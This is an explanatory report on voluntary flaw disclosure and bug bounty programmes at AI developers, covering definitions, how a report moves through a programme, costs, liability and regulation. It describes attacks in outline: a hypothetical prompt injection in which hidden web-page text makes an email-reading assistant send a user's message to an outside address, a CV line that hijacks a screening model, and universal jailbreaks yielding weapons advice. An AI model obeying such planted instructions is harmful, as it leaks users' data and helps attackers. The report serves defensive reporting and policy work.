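# Voluntary flaw disclosure and bug bounty programmes at AI developers

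## What a flaw disclosure programme is and how a report moves through it

A flaw disclosure programme is a published channel, with rules, through which people outside a company can report problems with its products. Several AI developers run one for their models and the applications built on them. If the developer also pays for qualifying reports, it is called a bounty programme. Both ideas come from software security and rest on assumptions that suit software better than AI.

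The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports between flaw finders and software makers for decades. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the work to two questions. Someone who learns of a weakness keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

### The terms

*Flaw* is the broadest term, covering any behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied rule on safety, security or other harm. A photo tool that keeps cropping white-haired people out of group pictures has a flaw, even if nobody has hacked it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the word in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* because the usual definition of a vulnerability excludes such cases. They judge whether something is a flaw by what the developer has written about the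 model's purpose and limits, so the same output can be a flaw in a finished chatbot but not in a raw model meant as a component.

A *security vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone read, change or disrupt data or systems without permission, such as a bug in a chat website that shows one customer another customer's conversations. A *jailbreak* gets past a model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving dangerous help. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but does so after a user rewords the request, the rewording is a jailbreak. Professional Security reports that British agencies call this a safeguard bypass. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests.

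In *prompt injection*, the attacker is someone other than the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

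An *incident* is something that has happened. The recruiter's system is flawed from the day it goes into use, but the incident occurs when the hidden line wins somebody an interview. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) use the narrower cybersecurity definition, an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. They contrast it with a wider usage that counts any harm connected with an AI system, whether or not an attacker was involved. Disclosure programmes deal with flaws, preferably ones that have not yet led to incidents.

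### Four arrangements

Outsiders test AI systems under four kinds of arrangement, which differ in who may take part, who pays and who may publish.

A plain disclosure programme accepts reports from anyone and does not pay for them. The finder usually keeps the right to publish after a delay. Anthropic runs one for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

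A public bounty programme is just as open, but the developer pays finders and tends to restrict publication more. OpenAI's security bounty rules, as posted by July 2024, offered up to $20,000 and required finders to keep details confidential until the company's security team released them, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report.

In an invited bounty programme, the developer chooses the participants. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's NDA covers even flaws it has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure.

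In contracted testing, a developer gives a chosen organisation access to a model before release, under an agreement that covers payment and publication. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, tests unreleased models for many developers. Governments do related work without a commercial contract. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute, describes the institute's voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call contracted research second-party evaluation. They class a developer's own staff as the first party and researchers with no contractual tie to the developer as third parties. They allow for grey areas, and the invited bounty looks like one, since its participants are outsiders who must sign a contract before they can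 submit anything.

### The path of one report

In this hypothetical example, a researcher is testing an AI assistant that browses the web and reads its user's email. The rules are mostly OpenAI's, because OpenAI publishes them in some detail.

The researcher publishes a web page with hidden text addressed to the assistant, fills a test mailbox with made-up emails, and asks the assistant to summarise the page. The assistant returns the summary but also sends one of the emails to an outside address. The researcher repeats the test twenty times and sees the leak thirteen times. This is often enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. When OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific risks, it accepted reports of hijacked assistants only if the behaviour recurred at least 50% of the time. OpenAI lets testers use only their own accounts unless it authorises more. A tester who comes across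 other people's data must stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

The person reporting the flaw then submits a web form that an outside platform such as Bugcrowd runs for the developer. Longpre and Appel want every such report to follow a standard format that gives the system, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for flaws in a model's output, how often the bad output appears. The developer should then confirm receipt quickly. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests doing so within two to three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for three. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and British, Dutch and Japanese partners. The agencies also advise firms to keep flaw reports out of ordinary customer support,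 where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

The developer's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the leak, judging how serious it is and deciding which team must act. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes during triage. In the security programme, it starts from Bugcrowd's standard severity ratings. It can change a rating at its sole discretion but promises a detailed explanation for any downgrade.

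The fix is less obvious than for ordinary software because no faulty line of code causes the leak. The developer can train the model to disregard instructions it finds in web pages, which lowers the attack's success rate. Or it can block the assistant from sending mail contents to a new address unless the user confirms, a limit that holds whatever the model produces. David C trusts this second kind of fix more. The researcher then tries the attack again. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure) gives the reporter the task of confirming the fix. Because the assistant runs on the developer's servers, users get the change without installing anything.

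The developer now pays the researcher. OpenAI promises public credit only to the first person to report a vulnerability, and only if the report leads to a change in code or configuration, so a second researcher who finds the same leak a day later may get no credit.

Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. Software makers usually give a confirmed vulnerability a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, and it doesn't assign them to jailbreaks. There will be no public record of the leaked email unless the developer issues a notice or the researcher writes up the case.

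None of the steps above involves telling other developers, though the same concealed text may work on their assistants too. In software security, a coordinator passes a report to everyone affected. CERT/CC does this, as does the US government through CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, but someone has to send them the report first.

| Step | Researcher knows | Developer knows | Other developers know | The state knows | The public knows |
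|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The hidden text, the leak, how often it works | Nothing, beyond traces in its logs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Submission | That the report has arrived | The researcher's account | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Triage | The verdict and severity rating | Likely cause, severity, any earlier reports | Nothing, unless someone warns them | Nothing, unless someone brings in an agency | Nothing |
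| Fix | Whether the attack still works | What changed and what risk remains | As at triage | As at triage | At most, that the product behaves differently |
| Reward | The sum | The sum, and what it has paid others | As at triage | As at triage | Nothing new |
| Publication | What the developer chose to explain | Everything above, plus outside reactions | Whatever the notice contains | Whatever the notice contains | Whatever the notice contains |

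### From software to AI

This sequence developed slowly in software security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across an internet whose users mostly knew and trusted one another. As a result, CERT/CC was created on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. It received vulnerability reports and passed them to the makers of the affected products.

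Disclosure was hardest to handle when a vendor did nothing. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it might publish earlier or later in unusual cases. It conceded that 45 days could be "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". But it argued that finders who saw no prospect of responsible publication often felt they had to go public to force the vendor to act. A known date gave the vendor time to work on a fix and the finder a reason to wait. CERT/CC refused to distribute working attack code, however, because it believed that far more people suffer from it than benefit.

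Vendors added their own bounties to this system. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has since become a critic of the secrecy that now often comes with the money. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, coordinated disclosure used to mean staying silent for a few months and then publishing, but the NDAs in many recent bounty programmes have eroded that practice.

Twitter, now X, extended the bounty from security flaws to algorithmic harms. In October 2020 users complained that the software that cropped pictures on the site did not treat all people equally. The software relied on a saliency model, which predicts where in a picture a viewer will look first. Twitter's own tests confirmed a bias, and Twitter (2021) released the model and its code and invited anyone with an account on the bounty platform HackerOne to look for further harms. Entries were open from 30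 July to 6 August 2021, and a panel of four judges helped to review them. Five winners shared $7,000, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, and the first prize was $3,500, according to IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge*.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists what the entrants found. The winning entry altered faces in controlled ways and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Another entrant found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, and a third found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter found the scoring rules the hardest part, because they had to be specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody had listed. It gave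 different kinds of harm different numbers of points, and graded both the code and each entrant's argument for why the finding mattered.

Twitter's contest was easier than most later programmes, partly because entrants had the model itself and could measure its behaviour as often as they liked. The findings also needed no period of secrecy, since knowing that a cropping tool prefers young faces is of little use to an attacker. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, where it would close any bias report as not applicable. AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called the algorithm relatively unimportant; opening the one that orders users' timelines would have mattered more. Twitter was already moving away from automatic cropping, so its remedy was largely to stop using the model.

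OpenAI (2023) launched its first bounty programme on 11 April 2023, with Bugcrowd handling submissions and payments. It was a conventional security programme, with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. OpenAI excluded model safety issues because they are complex to fix, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure* (2023) noted. In the programme's rules, OpenAI wrote that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it sent people who found jailbreaks to a separate, unpaid form. By March 2026 the programme had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That month's Safety Bug Bounty brought prompt injection into a paid public programme but still kept jailbreaks for occasional private campaigns.

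### Where AI flaws fit the software model badly

OpenAI's reason for the exclusion was partly self-serving, since a narrow programme is cheaper to run, but the difficulty was real. A software bug is normally either present or absent, and anyone who follows the same steps sees the same result. A model's output varies from run to run, and some errors are expected. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed message, and even thousands may call for no more than new training data, but a simple method for getting any message through is worth reporting. Someone has to decide where, between these cases, a mistake becomes a flaw.

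This is why developers ask how often an attack works, but a few trials give only a rough estimate. In the invented case above, the attack worked in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so the researcher cannot be sure that the attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. A developer who runs another 20 trials could get 9 successes and reject the report in good faith.

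Flaws in AI models can also be harder to repair than those in ordinary software. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command, by writing the query so that the database never treats the input as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and other text, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Other flaws may require the developer to retrain the model, alter its design or narrow its purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early comparison of the two fields that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or reduce performance.

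That point has held up better than the same comparison's claim that attacks on such systems are brittle and serve more as warnings than as practical threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. They also dispute that every fix must be slow, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. It is therefore fair to say that there is "no single patch", but an overstatement to say that there is "no quick remedy".

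Even a good fix is hard for an outsider to check. Most people use commercial models through the developer's servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that these users cannot see which version they are getting and cannot reproduce a problem after the developer has changed the model. Bieringer and colleagues write that a third party often cannot verify a report without access to the model or its data, which firms guard as trade secrets.

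A single flaw can affect many firms. In 2025 two people reported jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on chatbots from many companies, eight services in one case and seven in the other. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) records that CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five therefore had 50 days' notice and X had 17. The record includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six as unknown, although it also wrote that various vendors had changed their services.

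Sometimes there is no obvious firm to notify. CERT/CC once issued a note on a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model through many small corrections. The researchers who devised the method could not fix other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

Bieringer and colleagues conclude that any attempt to apply existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". That seems too strong for a case like the leaked email, which has an identifiable victim and a single developer who is in charge of the product and can restrict what the component involved is able to do. The conclusion is closer to the truth for a jailbreak that works on eight companies' models, where each company can treat the report as another company's responsibility.

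## Why a developer opens a programme: business reasons, public promises and law

A developer that invites outsiders to report flaws takes on work and expense that its competitors can avoid. Some developers have sound commercial reasons to invite reports. Most of the largest have also promised governments that they would, and part of what they promised is becoming law in Europe.

### What the firm gains

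*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in settings nobody considered during development. Outsiders add specialist knowledge and independence, and there are far more of them than any company could employ.

The evidence that outsiders find different flaws from a company's own staff comes mainly from ordinary software. In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) collected 21,422 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and worked out which came from Google's staff and which from outsiders. The outsiders' flaws differed significantly from the staff's. If both groups had been finding the same flaws, Google might have done better to close the bounty and hire more testers. People also reported the same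 flaw independently often enough to matter, which suggests that an attacker may well find what a researcher has found.

The team identified 170 flaws that attackers had already exploited, and these differed significantly from the flaws that either staff or outsiders reported. A programme can therefore receive many valid reports and still miss much of what attackers use.

Sivagnanam and colleagues also explain why counting reports is a poor way to value them. A report is worth little if staff would have found the flaw before any attacker did, and nothing if no attacker would ever have found it. Roughly, a report is worth *p* × *L* to the firm, where *p* is the probability that someone exploits the flaw before staff find and fix it, and *L* is what the firm would lose. If a leak would cost $50,000 in refunds and legal fees, a $500 report is worth more than its price once *p* exceeds 1%.

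*L* includes only the firm's own losses. If a jailbreak helps somebody make a weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers, so a report of the jailbreak is worth less to the firm than to the public. A purely commercial programme will tend to favour reports of flaws that hurt customers or the company.

### What a valid report costs

The usual claim is that bounties are cheaper than staff. Walshe and Simpson tested this in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, using data gathered in December 2018 and January 2019 from two bounty platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The average programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and brought in 156 valid reports, about 13 of them critical. They estimated that one more software engineer would cost $65,133 in the first year, based on a London salary of £41,700 plus recruitment costs. They concluded that a programme costs less than two extra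 engineers.

That is about $540 per valid report. An engineer would have to find about 121 valid flaws a year to match that cost. Walshe and Simpson did not measure how many an engineer finds, which they concede limits the comparison.

They also quote figures from an earlier study of the Chrome and Firefox bounties by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), from which one can do the same sum:

| Programme | Cost per year | Valid reports per year | Cost per report |
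|---|---|---|---|
| Average on HackerOne, to January 2019 | $83,950 | 156 | about $540 |
| Chrome, 2010–2013 | $177,025 | 167 | about $1,060 |
| Firefox, 2010–2013 | $240,170 | 63 | about $3,800 |

The browser study also favoured bounties over hiring, but SecurityWeek reported its authors' warning that the trade-off may differ for other kinds of software.

The HackerOne average is probably too low. It appears to cover only payments to hackers, not the cost of staff who read and check the reports. Walshe and Simpson's own price data also suggest a larger sum. Across 3,000 recently disclosed reports, the average payment was $7,924 for a critical flaw, $2,610 for a high-severity one, $786 for a medium one and $225 for a low one. A programme that received 156 reports a year in the same mix would pay about $236,000, more than the cost of three engineers. Perhaps hackers and firms disclose the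 more valuable reports more often, which would inflate this estimate. Even so, the gap is too wide for a firm to rely on "less than two engineers" when it sets a budget.

An AI developer will probably pay even more per report. Checking whether a jailbreak has produced usable weapons advice takes a chemist or a biologist, and staff must repeat the test because the model's output varies. Rewards may also be larger. A single report earning OpenAI's original top reward of $20,000 would use up nearly a quarter of what the average HackerOne programme spends in a year.

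### Reputation, and the alternatives open to a finder

A programme is also a form of advertising. Sivagnanam and colleagues note that it publicly signals a commitment to improving security. Whether that signal is accurate depends on the programme itself, and a customer who sees the announcement may never read the list of exclusions.

Outside pressure seems to affect how open a developer is willing to be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic set up its public channel for cyber jailbreaks only after the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, while its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks continued to require an NDA. They infer that pressure explains the difference more than the severity of the risk does. The difference could also exist because publishing a weapons jailbreak is more dangerous than publishing a cyber one, but that would better justify delaying publication than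 permanently preventing it.

Someone who finds a flaw but cannot report it, or gets nothing for reporting it, may sell it or post it publicly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists. Walshe and Simpson make a similar point about software, where criminal markets may pay about as much as the vendor. A bounty can win over people who would rather earn the money legally, but it does less to stop an unscrupulous seller, who can collect the bounty and also sell the jailbreak to a criminal before the developer fixes it.

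Preventing public posting may be cheaper, because many people who post jailbreaks do not seem to be holding out for money. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting routes, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They think that confusing channels contribute to a culture in which people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. An easy-to-find address and a prompt human reply would prevent some of this posting without a bounty.

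### Staff time and embarrassment

The largest cost missing from the published figures is the staff time spent reading reports. Walshe and Simpson cite research in which people who ran programmes named the volume of poor submissions and the expense of processing them as a major concern. Suppose four invalid reports arrive for every valid one, and each report takes two hours. A programme with 156 valid reports a year would then need 1,560 hours of staff time, or 39 full-time weeks. The work is also heaviest at the start. The delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws within a week of opening its programme.

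A programme can also embarrass its developer, and that harm is harder to estimate in money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. The developer usually decides how serious the jailbreak is, so it has a motive to understate its severity. A company with no programme avoids this embarrassment and can keep saying that it knows of no serious jailbreak.

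### Does a record of known flaws help plaintiffs?

Some lawyers worry that a programme produces evidence against the firm that runs it. In American law, a plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. What care was reasonable depends partly on what the defendant knew, so a dated email describing a jailbreak would help a plaintiff if the firm then did nothing for months. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks for this reason.

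Barton-Cooper and Gleave extend the argument to incoming reports, and say that a lab has a perverse incentive not to acknowledge them. Barton-Cooper's example is xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which excludes model issues from its bounty programme and gives an email address for them instead. Barton-Cooper reports sending a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with screenshots of harmful answers that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply.

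This is one party's account, and it does not explain why nobody answered. The company may have acted on the report without replying, or nobody may have read it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention understaffing and disorganisation as possible causes. The case shows how silence looks to a finder, but it is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits caused it.

Ignoring reports would also be a poor way to act on that fear, because a finder who emails one keeps a copy, with the date and the automated reply. If someone later causes harm with the reported jailbreak, the plaintiff can use that copy to show that the firm received a warning, and the firm will have no evidence that it acted on the warning.

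A developer that avoids warnings by having no reporting channel may still be held liable when a stranger misuses its model. Courts usually ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developers' own public statements about misuse, together with experts' warnings, support the conclusion that it was. A plaintiff may therefore not need to point to any particular report. They add that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Once most developers accept reports, the lack of a channel therefore becomes evidence of negligence as well.

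Not all AI companies follow this custom yet. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products and found no reporting channel at 96 (36%). They suggest that many of these companies are young and put growth ahead of security processes. A small vendor could still argue that many of its peers had no channel either, but a leading developer would find that argument harder to make.

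The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated the lack of a channel for vulnerability reports as a failing in its own right. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, reviewed two decades of the FTC's data-security cases against companies. In five complaints, against HTC America, Fandango, TRENDnet, ASUS and the owner of CafePress, the FTC called it unreasonable to have no process for receiving and addressing vulnerability reports from outsiders. The FTC alleged that ASUS took four months to fix one reported flaw and another four to tell customers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. CERT/CC cites the ASUS complaint in its advice about vendors that have no such process.

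These cases only partly resolve the worry about liability. The FTC acted under consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, rather than negligence law. Its complaints make allegations, usually of several failings at once. All five cases concern conventional security flaws, so they are a better guide to liability for a leaked mailbox than for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

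Fixing a reported flaw also makes a lawsuit less likely, which can outweigh the help that the firm's records give a plaintiff. In an invented example, a reported jailbreak has a 2% chance of leading to a $100 million harm, and a plaintiff would win half the time against a firm with no records. The firm's expected damages are $1 million. If it logs and fixes the flaw, its records might raise the plaintiff's chance of winning to 70%, but if the fix also cuts the chance of harm to 0.2%, the expected damages fall to $140,000. On these figures, the records leave the firm worse off only if the fix reduces the risk by less than about 29%. That can happen with AI because some fixes work only partly, so a firm has reason to test its fixes but little reason to refuse reports.

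The liability argument is strongest against a firm that opens a programme and then neglects it. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public statements as evidence of the care it owed. If a developer promises an answer within three days and takes three months, a plaintiff can hold the delay against that promise. The publication advises companies to make only realistic promises and keep them, and it explicitly does not advise them to do without policies.

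It is uncertain how much of this a court would accept. Fathom says there is relatively little precedent on liability for new AI technology. Most viable claims are settled before judgment, and a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. Developers evidently care about their liability, since OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a state bill to limit it, though it later retreated from that position. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to document risks, or count such documents as evidence of care. Legislatures could also impose strict liability for some risks, so that a company would have to pay for the harm however careful it was, and not knowing about a flaw would be no defence.

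### What companies promised the White House

The most specific public promise came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the fourth, on outside reports, the companies promised either to use "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage people to report weaknesses responsibly, including "unsafe behaviors", or to extend the bug bounties they already ran to cover AI. Eight more companies accepted the same wording that September, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

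The promise covers only "systems within scope". For the first seven companies, that meant models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else released by July 2023. For the companies that joined in September, it meant models more powerful than the best each had made by then. These limits mattered in 2023 but exclude little now, because today's leading models are far more powerful than the models of that time.

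The "or" in the promise also lets a company keep it by adding a chatbot's website and accounts to an ordinary security bounty, without paying anyone for a jailbreak. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* criticised OpenAI because its bounty excluded issues with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often in a weak form, and gave bug bounties as an example. The phrase "unsafe behaviors" supports the critics' view of the promise's purpose, but OpenAI could defend itself on the literal wording.

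Nothing in the document provides for a penalty, an inspection or a progress report. The companies said that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and Congress has passed no such law for frontier developers. President Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of administration, but nobody formally withdrew the companies' commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

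### How far they kept the promise

Wang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

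The 16 companies scored 53% on average overall but only 34.4% for third-party reporting, where eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues found the low reporting scores especially surprising because a company that pays for reports has good reason to say so publicly.

The 34.4% is an average across two indicators: whether the company set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it brought AI systems into its existing bug bounty. The 16 companies could earn 32 points in total, and the average implies that they earned 11. Since eight companies earned none, three of the others must have met both indicators and five only one. But the White House had joined the two options with "or", so a company had to do only one of them to keep its promise. Read that way, half the companies showed that they had kept it.

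OpenAI must be one of the three with full marks, because Wang and colleagues list the five indicators it failed and neither of these is among them. At the time, its public bounty still excluded jailbreaks. A company could therefore get full marks on this commitment despite the gap that Transformer complained about. The scores show whether a company had something that qualified as a bounty, but little about what it would pay for.

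A score of zero is also limited evidence, because the companies had not promised to publish proof on this point and researchers could have missed an invitation-only programme. They would probably have found an open bounty, though, since they were searching for one. The scores are nearly two years old and predate programmes such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the promise changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI had opened its bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% across all the commitments, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better; if so, the White House mostly got companies to write down what they were already doing or planning. They propose that under future agreements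 each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did to keep each promise, which would at least separate new programmes from old ones.

### Hiroshima and Seoul

Later international texts covered more organisations but set weaker expectations. In October 2023, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima process. In the version on the Japanese foreign ministry's website, they tell organisations to look for vulnerabilities after release. Organisations are then "encouraged to consider, for example" helping third parties and users to report problems through bounties, contests or prizes, so a firm that considered a bounty and rejected it would have followed this provision in full.

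The code addresses any organisation that develops advanced AI systems. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed it, although they have signed some national commitments. The code is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that disregard its passage on bounties.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies again made the promise in their own names. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to implementing current best practices, including "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". This is firmer than the G7's wording but vaguer than the White House's, since it doesn't mention any particular incentive. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but the commitments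 are still voluntary.

xAI signed in Seoul, although it had never signed the White House commitments. If Barton-Cooper's account is accurate, the company offered people who found jailbreaks an email address and no incentive. xAI could reply that its security bounty already rewards the reporting of "vulnerabilities". The word "issues" makes that reply less convincing, but the signatories appointed nobody to decide such disputes.

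### Where Europe is turning promises into duties

ETSI, a European standards body, published its AI security standard, EN 304 223, in late 2025. The standard is more specific than the White House was about the channel for reporting flaws, but it requires less spending because developers do not have to offer a bounty. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) explains that organisations which develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy to comply. Developers must also provide security updates where possible, tell the businesses that run their systems about them, and have a plan for flaws that are hard to fix.

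Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and so gains if companies take the standard seriously. Woolslayer nevertheless makes clear that the standard is not itself a legal requirement, but expected European countries to adopt it nationally by late 2026 and thought it would influence auditors, regulators and buyers. If a customer writes the standard into a contract, the supplier is contractually bound to follow it. The standard could also matter in a negligence case, because courts give weight to industry standards.

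The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, though it does not directly require anyone to run a disclosure programme. It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

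In that chapter, signatories promise to keep monitoring their models after release. The code lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as examples of how to do this, so a signatory can use other methods. Signatories make more definite promises to independent external evaluators, including free access for an adequate number of them to the signatories' most capable released models for this monitoring. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, through legal action or technical means such as closing accounts.

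The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, but the company may not use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to the 45 days that CERT/CC chose in 2000. An evaluator under these terms is much freer to publish than a bounty participant whose NDA never ends. The promise is less useful to someone who finds a jailbreak without having been given access as an evaluator.

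Breaking the code weakens a signatory's evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but does not by itself lead to a fine. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, it gained that power on 2 August 2026. Developers that never signed the code have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

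The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024, imposes the clearest legal duties. It applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, including any remote processing that a product needs to function. It would normally cover an assistant installed on a phone, but generally not a chatbot used only through a browser. Its first reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

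From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and give an address for reports. Authorities can fine manufacturers that break these rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The 24-hour clock starts only when there is evidence that someone has exploited the flaw maliciously, so a researcher's report does not start it by itself. For example, the maker of the assistant that leaked a test email after reading hidden text on a web page would have to notify the authorities if it found in its logs that a criminal had used the same trick on real customers. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice fits the regulation badly, since it may put nobody's device or data at risk. The strictest of these duties therefore apply to the flaws that conventional security programmes already accept, while jailbreaks still fall mostly under the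 AI Act and voluntary promises.

The table, current as of early December 2026, is ordered from free choice to legal duty. None of the laws in it requires a developer to pay for reports.

| Basis | What a developer must do about flaw reports | Who is covered | What follows a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own decision | Whatever it chooses | Any developer | Missed reports, and possibly weaker evidence of care in court | Open to every firm |
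| Hiroshima code of conduct | Consider ways to encourage reports, such as bounties | Organisations developing advanced AI | No penalty | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Give third parties an incentive to report | Companies that signed | No penalty; public criticism | Voluntary; more signatories by February 2025 |
| White House commitments | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bounty | 16 companies | No penalty; public criticism | Never formally withdrawn |
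| ETSI EN 304 223 | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Organisations that adopt the standard or accept it by contract | Failed audit or breach of contract; possible evidence of negligence | Published late 2025; not itself law |
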